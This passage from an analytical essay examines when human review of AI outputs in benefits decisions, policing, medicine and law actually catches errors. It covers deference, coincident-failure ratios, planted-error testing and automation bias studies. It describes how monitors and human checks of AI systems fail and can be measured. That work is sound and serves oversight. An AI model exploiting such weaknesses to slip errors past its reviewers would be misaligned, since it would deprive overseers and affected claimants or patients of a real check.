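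Trust in human experts raises a related difficulty. John Hardwig gave the classic philosophical account of such trust in 1985. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use a definition from a later writer who follows him: we depend on an expert when we have good reason to believe their claim but cannot assess its truth ourselves. A patient who agrees to surgery because a radiologist found a tumour depends on the radiologist in this way. If the third premise required the patient to be able to find a mistake in the scan, most medicine would be impossible.

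The radiologist, however, could have discovered the error. She looked at the scan, can explain what she saw, and stands behind her report, so the patient can rely on her without repeating her work. The premise should therefore require only that *somebody* who stands behind the claim could have discovered that it was wrong. In the payslip case, nobody at the agency meets even this weaker requirement, because the developers have never seen the claimant's file and the official has seen only the summary.

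Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when it is rational to defer to an AI system that outperforms human experts. The boldest answer he considers is that users should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict, and the main argument for it is based on track records. Suppose the agency's system is right on 95% of claims, while the official would be right on 85% if she relied on experience alone. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, and the system's higher overall accuracy means it must be right in more of these cases than she is. If she follows her own judgement every time they disagree, the agency's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

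Lange nonetheless rejects complete deference. The system may have missed something that the user knows, and its good record makes people assume that it has already taken everything into account. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. He proposes that people defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested.
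- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

An official who sees only the summary could follow this rule perfectly and still refuse the claimant with the misread wage, because none of the four situations is visible to her. If she opened the payslip, she would have an independent reason not to defer to the system. The track-record argument compares the system with her experience, but reading the payslip is a better way to find out what the claimant earns than relying on either. Lange's account is therefore an argument against verifying everything, but it also gives the agency a reason to keep the payslip available to her. He expects few current systems to meet the account's requirements.

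Fok distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by its strategy. By the second standard, an official who follows a system that is usually right has done nothing wrong, but the claimant has still lost her rent money because of the outcome. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make a similar point using the principle, defended by several philosophers, that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a false income figure cannot be a proper reason for refusal. They add that someone can break this rule blamelessly, like a person who goes to the fridge for milk without knowing that a thief has taken it. The official may be equally blameless, but the agency still owes the claimant a better reason than the one it gave.

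A harder case is a system that does something no person can check. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference may be rational, and human intervention undesirable, when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that they cannot verify, or could verify only in an unreasonably long time. If software found early cancers from patterns that no radiologist can see, it would be perverse to withhold it for that reason. But the argument here is about imposing burdens. A patient can decline the biopsy that the software suggests, and the biopsy will show whether the software was right. A claimant or a suspect has no such choice. Still, some burdens are justified even when nobody can check the decision in time, such as the jolt of an automatic emergency brake.

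The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one above. If a serious burden depends on facts about a particular person, and evidence of those facts is reasonably available, the institution should keep that evidence usable at the decision point. It doesn't follow that someone must consult the evidence every time, or that institutions may never act on an output nobody can check.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a decision by a machine can itself be an injustice even when human experts agree that it is right. In her view, when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. Her argument rests on our responsibility for one another and our shared vulnerability, so it would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Verification alone can't meet this demand, because a clerk could check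 every fact in a prisoner's file and feel no responsibility for the prisoner. But it is hard to see how a judge could own a decision to imprison someone if she had no way to find out whether the facts behind it were true.

### What the duty protects

A duty to verify falls on whoever makes the decision, while a duty to keep verification possible falls mainly on the people who buy and design the system and set the official's workload. The second idea appears in US law, which exempts some medical software from regulation partly on condition that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations.

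The second duty also takes much less time to meet. Suppose opening the documents and checking the facts takes 15 minutes per claim. Checking all 10,000 claims would take 2,500 hours. If the agency set aside 250 hours, the official could check any 1,000 of them, choosing those that looked doubtful or would do the most harm if they were wrong. Every claim would be open to checking, even though she could not check them all. This works only if she can hold back a doubtful refusal when her hours run out. Otherwise, the claims that arrive in the last week of the month are not verifiable.

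Source evidence is the most obvious thing to protect, but storing it is not enough. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. As Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recount, the crew had a schedule of commercial flights but missed this one, partly because of confusion over time zones. The ship's systems also showed that the plane was climbing, when an attacking plane would have been descending, but this information was on screens far from the one that tracked its path. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise for the job could reach it without unreasonable effort and recognise that it contradicts the output. By that standard, a payslip in an archive that takes three days to search is not accessible to an official who must decide today.

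Time has to be protected separately, since the HireVue recruiters already have the recordings.

The official also needs the skill to assess a claim without the system's help. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how people can lose this skill. Those who always start from the system's answer get less practice in weighing evidence and detecting errors, and may then lose confidence in their ability to judge without it. Lange thinks that his form of deference reduces this danger, because users must stay alert for reasons to withhold it. This seems optimistic, because if the system is right 95% of the time, a person who defers by default may go for weeks without exercising her own judgement. It would be safer for the agency to have each official assess a few claims a week from the original documents, with the system switched off.

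Finally, she needs the authority to reject the output without being punished, which is sometimes called operator contestability. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that requiring a long justification for departing from a recommendation, but none for following it, discourages disagreement. They cite Pozzi's 2023 study of NarxCare, a system that advises American physicians on prescribing. Physicians who depart from its recommendations risk being flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licence. They also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. An agency could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases, so that an official who accepts a recommended refusal also has to name the document that supports it.

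Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools to help people use the opportunities they have. One is the reflection machine, a program that questions the user about a recommendation. A medical version that Haselager and colleagues described in 2024 asks why the system made the recommendation, whether there are other interpretations, and what the system may have overlooked. The reflection machine could be biased too, or ask about the wrong things. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it gives people less to defer to because it asks questions rather than stating facts. That is partly convincing, although a question about one symptom can still distract a doctor from another.

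They also acknowledge that reflection takes time that some decisions don't allow, and that people may start to answer the questions mechanically if reflection is compulsory. They hope that unpredictable follow-up questions will prevent this, but warn that users and chatbots may adapt to each other over the long run. A more basic limit for verification is access to the evidence. If a reflection machine asks the official whether the documents support the income figure, the question helps if she can open the payslip, but otherwise she can only reflect on the summary.

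The other tool, the defeater proposed by Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, supplies the missing information. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the system in a specific case, such as a warning that the scan of the payslip is blurred. A rebutting defeater gives independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a bank statement showing monthly deposits of €1,090. Too many defeaters would overwhelm the user, who might learn to dismiss them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that defeaters usually make her less dependent on the main algorithm but leave her just as dependent on the arrangement as a whole, since somebody else has chosen what to show her.

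### When checking means doing the work again

This is easiest to arrange when the output is a single figure or a yes-or-no recommendation. Relins and Birks argue that human review breaks down when institutions use general-purpose AI, meaning language models that will attempt any task described in words. With a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, the tool performs a task at which developers have measured its accuracy, and the officer does a different one, judging whether the score fits what else is known, whereas a language model that summarises an intelligence file does the analyst's own job.

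To find an error in the analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or be able to work it out. Relins and Birks argue that if the reviewer can do this, the system's contribution is redundant, and if not, the reviewer has to replicate the work that the system was supposed to save. An institution therefore can't have both the full savings and full oversight. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and this part of it is a conceptual argument, so the best test is to apply it to particular tasks.

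A lawyer whose AI assistant has drafted a brief with twelve citations can look up the cited cases in a database to confirm that they exist, which takes perhaps a minute each. She can then read the relevant passages to see whether they support the points in the brief, which might take ten minutes each. In a little over two hours, she has checked every citation in a document that might have taken her several days to write. She didn't need to know the right cases in advance, and the assistant's work was not redundant. The dilemma fails here because checking an answer can be easier than finding it, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than factorising 8,051.

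Suppose that a detective asks a language model to summarise a 300-page case file. The summary contains 20 statements, each with a page reference, and she checks them all in 20 minutes. Every one is accurate. But the summary omits a neighbour's statement on page 212 that he saw the suspect at home at the time of the burglary. As Relins and Birks warn, relevant evidence can be missing, and the whole can mislead even if no single element is wrong. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the detective would have to read the whole file, which would take ten hours at two minutes a page.

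The two examples differ more in the type of error than in the type of document. A reviewer can find false statements by checking each statement in the summary, so the work grows with the length of the summary. Omissions leave no trace there, so the reviewer has to look for them in the file, and that work grows with the length of the file. The lawyer has the same problem if her brief leaves out a judgment that goes against her client, because she can find it only by doing the research herself.

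Some ways of looking for omissions take less work, but all of them can miss something. If the detective reads 30 of the 300 pages at random, she has a 10% chance of landing on page 212. If evidence for the alibi appeared on ten different pages, she would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. She could also search the file for the date of the burglary, or use a checklist of what every such file should contain, which would show her that a witness statement is unaccounted for. Or she could show the summary to the suspect's lawyer before anyone decides on a charge. The suspect knows where he was that night and will notice that his alibi is missing, though he may not know that the neighbour saw him.

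Other faults in a summary are hard to define rather than hard to find. The summary might give the neighbour's statement only half a sentence near the end, and two careful detectives could disagree about how much space it deserved. Relins and Birks stress that open-ended analysis often has no agreed standard of correctness. Even where some standard exists, it may cover only part of what matters. They cite a 2025 study by Rein, which found that AI-written code that passed its automated tests was frequently still unfit for use.

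The dilemma therefore applies to omissions and emphasis, but mostly not to what a document states. Relins and Birks recommend that public services prefer narrow tools where they can do the job, and that police forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence about it. A less drastic rule would let detectives use a summary to find their way around a file, but require them to read more than the summary before deciding to charge someone.

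Even this rule is difficult to apply, because a summary written for one purpose can later be used for another. In one of Relins and Birks's examples, an officer uses AI to summarise an incident report, which seems harmless until a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The supervisor could check the original report, as the detective does, but only if it is attached and there is time to read it.

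## Independent errors: what a second check adds

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that what it says is true. He is discussing whether someone can confirm a thing by looking it up in a table that exists only in their imagination. The second copy of the paper would match the first even if the reporter had made the story up.

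Suppose the fictional benefits agency asks a second official to sign every refusal, but shows him the same summary that the first official saw. Both signatures then depend on a single reading of the payslip. Giving the second official a different summary would be a better check, unless both summaries were based on that same reading.

### When agreement is evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Counting how many other experts take each side can mislead, as Goldman shows with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a thousand followers give a stranger no more reason to believe the guru than the stranger already had. Likewise, four people who repeat a rumour they heard from one source add no evidence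 to what that source said.

The argument uses Bayes' rule, on which a piece of evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose X has asserted a claim H, and Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds in favour of H by

P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

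Y can meet this condition without ignoring X. A second eyewitness meets it by having seen the event himself. But Y could also listen to X's reasons, think of objections X overlooked, and agree only after finding that they fail. So an official who starts from the system's recommendation can still add evidence, provided she would have rejected some wrong recommendations.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the opinions of non-independent believers sometimes have value as further evidence, and finds the examples of the guru and the rumour unconvincing. He has a point, because people often consider whether a rumour is plausible before they pass it on, and if that makes them more likely to repeat a true one, each repetition is some evidence. This is compatible with the formula, so the dispute is about how often people who repeat a claim have exercised any judgement of their own.

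The condition is also easy to meet. An official who upheld every correct recommendation and 99 out of 100 wrong ones would be partly independent in this sense, but she would protect few claimants from wrong recommendations.

### How many errors escape

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper about AI systems that write, defend and test software, adapts a formula from the 1980s that puts a number on error independence, that is, on whether the checker is especially prone to miss the system's own errors. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the system errs on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses an error on that case. If nothing else connects the two on a given case, an error gets through with probability *b*(*x*)*t*(*x*). Averaged over all cases, which is what E stands for, the rate of escaped errors is

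E[*bt*] = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates, and it equals the probability that both fail if system and checker fail independently. The covariance is positive if the checker tends to be weak on the same cases as the system, and negative if it tends to be strong where the system is weak.

Suppose 80% of the agency's claims are easy. The system errs on 1% of these, and the official, who can now open the file, misses 10% of the errors. The other 20% are hard, perhaps because the claimant has three part-time jobs and the payslips are bad photocopies. The system errs on 21% of these, and the official misses 60% of the errors. The system's average error rate is still 5%, and the official's average miss rate is 20%.

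| | Claims | System's errors | Errors the official misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 80 | 8 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 420 | 252 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 260 |

A manager who knew only the averages would multiply the system's 5% error rate by the official's 20% miss rate and expect 100 errors to escape in 10,000 claims, but 260 do. The covariance between the two rates is 0.016, which accounts for the other 160. The official's chance of missing an error averages 20% across all claims, but she misses more than half of the errors the system actually makes, because most of them are in the hard files.

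The coincident-failure ratio is the observed rate of errors that pass the check, divided by the rate expected if the system and checker failed independently. Here it is 260 ÷ 100, or 2.6. A ratio of 1 means independence, a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail on the same cases, and a lower one means that they tend to fail on different cases. Ghanem stresses that the ratio is a property of the pair, so the same official might have a ratio of 1 with a different system whose errors came, for example, from an outdated table of income limits, which affects easy and hard claims alike.

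These figures also show how strong her agreement is as evidence that a recommendation is correct. If she upholds 98% of the system's 9,500 correct recommendations, she approves 9,310 of them, along with 260 of the 500 wrong ones. Of the recommendations she approves, 2.7% are then wrong, compared with 5% before her review. If she had been independent of the system and missed only 100 errors, that share would have been about 1.1%.

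A check with a low ratio can still miss every error, so anyone who reports the ratio should report the miss rate beside it. A reviewer who always approves misses easy and hard errors alike. His miss rate never varies, so the covariance is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, but all 500 errors get through. The official who saw only the summary was independent of the system in the same useless way, because she would have missed a plausible false wage from any source.

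The ratio also has a maximum that differs between checkers, so comparing them by the ratio alone is risky. No more errors can escape than the system makes, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the checker's average miss rate. That maximum is 5 for the official and 1 for the reviewer who always approves.

The agency would benefit more from training that helps the official catch errors in hard claims. Halving her miss rate on hard claims would prevent 126 errors from escaping, compared with four if training halved her miss rate on easy claims.

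### Planting errors

An agency cannot look up *b* and *t* directly. Ghanem proposes estimating the ratio from a set of cases with known errors, some made by the system and others planted by testers without the system's help. The ratio is then the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by the miss rate on the planted ones.

In the agency's case, testers could take 200 random claims that the system has assessed correctly, change the recommendation or a figure behind it in each, and mix them into the official's normal work. Suppose she misses 40 of these errors, or 20%. A panel of specialists then reassesses 1,000 claims from the original documents and finds that the system got 50 wrong, of which the official had upheld 26, or 52%. She therefore missed the system's own errors 2.6 times as often as the planted ones. The estimate is rough with samples of this size, but its 95%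 confidence interval, about 1.8 to 3.8, excludes the ratio of 1 expected if her errors were independent of the system's.

The result depends on which errors the testers plant. If the errors are obvious, such as a monthly wage of €109,000 for a claimant, the official will spot nearly all of them and the ratio will look worse than it is. The ratio also depends on how many of the planted errors are in hard files. If the testers put 84% of them there, to match the system's own errors, the official will miss 52% of the planted errors, the same share as for the system's errors. The ratio then falls to 1, although just as many of the system's errors escape as before.

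Both ways of planting errors are legitimate, but they measure different things. Planting errors in randomly chosen claims shows how far off the manager's simple multiplication is. To test whether the official misses the system's errors for some reason besides difficulty, such as having trusted its summary, errors are planted in claims as difficult as those the system gets wrong. If she missed 80% of the system's errors on hard claims but only 60% of the errors planted in equally hard claims, difficulty could not explain the difference.

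Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model changes, and separately for each class of error, because a checker may be independent of a system on one kind of mistake but not on another. This is good advice, but an agency also needs the overall ratio. If it sorted its claims by difficulty and looked only at the separate ratios, it would find 1 for the easy claims and 1 for the hard ones, and might conclude that there was no problem. Ghanem also warns that the test cases must stay secret and change regularly, because someone who knows them can prepare for them.

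### Cases that are hard for everyone

In the worked example, the official never sees the system's reasoning, and the system receives no input from her. They fail together only because some files are hard. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA paper, proved that this shared difficulty is enough to rule out independence. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Engineers hoped that independent teams would produce programs that failed independently.

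Eckhardt and Lee define θ(*x*) as the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose programs would fail on input *x*. If an organisation picks two of them at random, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a double failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. So two programs from the same population fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

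They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, 60%. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual chance is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but when one lands tails, the second condition probably holds, so the other is more likely to land tails too.

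The teams work independently, and their successes and failures on any one input may be independent too, but across all inputs those outcomes are not. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complains that builders of such systems had used "independent" for all three ideas as if each followed from the last. Littlewood describes the same effect in hardware. If an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same design and one fails to start, that is a reason to think that conditions are unusually stressful and that the other pump is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, every pump of that type fails under one set of conditions in ten and works under the other nine, so the second pump is no help.

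Adding more checkers of the same kind can therefore reduce failures less than expected. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a single program fails on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Under their assumptions about how much inputs vary in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

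Adding reviewers can even make things worse. Suppose the benefits agency appoints three officials, each as good as the first, who review every claim separately and decide by majority. On easy claims, the panel misses 2.8% of errors, compared with 10% for one official. On hard claims, each official misses 60% of errors but the panel misses 65%, because a majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely. In total, the panel misses about 274 errors, compared with 260 for one official. Testing the panel with errors planted in random claims would not reveal this, because it would miss only 15% of them and appear to be an improvement.

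The agency would do better to reassess a claim whenever any one of the three raises an objection. About 91 errors would still go undetected, whereas a manager who assumed their errors were independent would have expected 4. This approach would also mean more work and more objections to correct decisions.

### Twenty-seven programs

In theory, failures will coincide unless all cases are equally hard, but the theory doesn't predict how much. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote programs from the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each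 program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Twenty-seven programs passed, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such cases. The actual number was roughly ten times that, a difference of about a hundred standard deviations.

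Shared teaching does not adequately explain the common faults, because a preliminary analysis found all of them in programs from both universities. One fault came from a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or the angle at an end point is zero. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Afterwards, the students gave very similar answers about which parts of the task had given them the most trouble.

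Programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases. Counting the misconceptions that two checks share is therefore not enough to tell whether they are independent.

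The experiment has limits, most of which Knight and Leveson point out. It covers one problem, and the programs are short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared. The experiment also counts two programs as failing together even if they made different errors. Each program produced 241 results per case, and an error in any one of them counted as a failure. If two programs got different results wrong, their outputs would have disagreed, so comparing outputs would have caught some of the 1,255 cases.

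Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did. They had concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, and that safety-critical uses should wait for more evidence. Their basic finding seems solid, and researchers who repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents also found many shared failures.

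### Checks that fail on different cases

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs from a single population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) consider teams required to work differently, for example by using different programming languages or testing methods. Their programs come from two populations, each with its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between these patterns replaces the variance in the formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so in theory two deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones.

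The agency could also have a second official who ignores the payslips and compares the system's income figure with what employers have reported to the tax office. Bad photocopies don't affect his check, but he makes mistakes for other reasons, such as employers reporting late. Suppose late reports are more common among the easy claims, so that he misses 22.5% of errors there and 10% on the hard ones. His average miss rate is 20%, the same as his colleague's, and the two would look equally good on errors planted at random. But he misses only 60 of the system's 500 errors, while she misses 260. His coincident-failure ratio is 0.6.

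It would be unwise to count on a result like this. Littlewood thinks the covariance is probably not negative in practice, because a problem that is hard by one method is often fairly hard by another. It is safer to conclude that, other things being equal, two different methods do better than two instances of one method. *Value of independence between experts* similarly argues that a group of experts is less likely to accept an error if its members criticise a hypothesis from a wider range of viewpoints. On this view, it matters more that the experts know different things than that they have avoided talking to each other.

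A different method can also be a worse one. If the tax records were so out of date that the second official missed 70% of errors on every claim, his mistakes would be independent of the system's, but he would still let 350 errors through.

The agency can settle such questions by counting, because its errors are common. This is impossible where errors are extremely rare and serious. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that has to be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose two programs each fail on one case in 10,000. If they are independent, they fail together on one case in 100 million. If their coincident-failure ratio is 10, they fail together on one in 10 million. Testers would need something like 100 million cases to tell these rates apart. Knight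 and Leveson estimated that an unusual radar event might occur every ten minutes in real use, and at that rate collecting the cases would take about 1,900 years.

When nobody can measure independence, engineers have to design for it by choosing checks whose errors have different physical causes. Nuclear early warning is the standard example. The United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, a principle called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while ground radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile. Sunlight on clouds, which caused the false alarm from Soviet satellites in Petrov's case, does not look like a missile on radar. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported an attack when its signals bounced off the rising moon, which would not have looked like a launch to an infrared satellite.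 The second sensor also has to report in time, and ground radar was too late to help Petrov because a distant missile starts out below its horizon.

Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack makes false alarms less likely but missed attacks more likely. If each sensor independently misses one real attack in a hundred, a rule that requires both to report it will miss about one in fifty. This seems the right choice for nuclear weapons, because responding to a false alarm would start a war. Similarly, an agency that refused a claim only when both the system and an official found against the claimant would make fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful payments.

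Different sensors don't provide independent checks if their signals pass through a shared system. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because test data had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the people who ran the satellites and radars, none of whom had detected anything. The check worked only because the officers bypassed the screens, since the fault had affected those but not the sensors.

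Other cases are hard for both sensors. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and the alert went up to President Yeltsin. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Confirmation by a satellite would have been correct, but more sensors of either kind could not have shown what the rocket was for. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

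## Whether a human reviewer is independent of the system's answer

In the worked example, the benefits official and the system failed on the same claims only because some files were hard for both. If she reads the system's recommendation before she opens the file, its errors can also directly cause her to make errors. Ghanem points out that someone who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer fails independently of the machine.

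This problem is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both forms, with people acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems the system had failed to flag. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

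### How an answer influences the person checking it

The simplest way a system's answer can influence a reviewer is through anchoring. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. A system's recommendation is much more informative than a number from a wheel, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to give it some weight. But when the system is wrong, its recommendation also pulls her towards the wrong answer, and she doesn't know which cases those are.

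The system's answer also affects where a reviewer looks. Suppose a claimant's file contains twelve payslips, eleven for about €1,090 and one for €1,900 from a month with a holiday bonus, and the system has used the €1,900. An official who opens the file to check whether the claimant earns €1,900 will find a payslip for that amount and may stop there. If her form required her to enter the claimant's earnings herself, she would have to go through the payslips and would probably notice that the other eleven are for much less.

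A reviewer's vigilance can also decline. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, conclude from decades of research on automation that people monitor a system less actively as it becomes more reliable, so the reliability that makes a system attractive also weakens the human check on it.

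The agency could still reasonably prefer a more accurate system, even if the official misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose the system's errors fell from 500 to 50, and the share that the official missed rose from 52% to 80%. Only 40 errors would get through, compared with 260 before. But she would catch 10 errors instead of 240 for the same hours of work.

Finally, the reviewer and the system may be using the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy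 on average, while the clinical history did. Very confident predictions improved accuracy, and uncertain ones reduced it.

In the model that best fits the data, this results from two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in those who have it. When the radiologist sees the shadow, the odds of disease rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the AI then reports the same shadow and nothing else, the probability is still 31%. A radiologist who counts the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%. One who also underrates the AI might multiply by only two, but would still get 47%.

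So people can distrust a system and still combine its answer badly with their own. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. The result for clinical history also suggests that a human reviewer can contribute most by examining something the system has not.

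### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong answers affect experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the supposed AI seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

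*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* allows a more direct comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's findings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel). The last two columns of the table show how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable. Each figure is based on 30 readings.

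| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. It is less clear whether it can protect a reader completely, because the brain-scan study had very few readers in each group, and even the most experienced mammogram readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They might have got some of those wrong without a suggestion too, but they never rated the mammograms that way. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of 40 cases.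 A real tool with that record would soon lose its users' trust, but rarer errors might be harder to notice.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

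The group shown some flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Its leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Because the flawed group also received sound advice in three cases, reading a wrong recommendation probably lowered performance more than these averages suggest.

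In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. The experiment did not cover problems that an AI fails to mention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that, in hospital data on blood clots in the lungs, radiologists agreed with 97.2% of the AI's negative results but only 84.1% of its positive ones.

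The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several others in which officials often overrode the advice. Like the agreement rate for VioGén, these override rates don't show whether people were correcting errors. In one sentencing study that the review covers, judges were independent of the algorithm in an undesirable way, because a convict's race helped to predict when they departed from its advice, and black convicts received longer sentences.

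The best evidence that people can check an answer well after seeing it comes from a court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on cases in which a company sues over an old debt and the defendant never responds. The court must check that the company has met a list of legal requirements, such as proving the date of the last payment. An AI assistant states whether each requirement is met and links to the supporting passage in the original filing.

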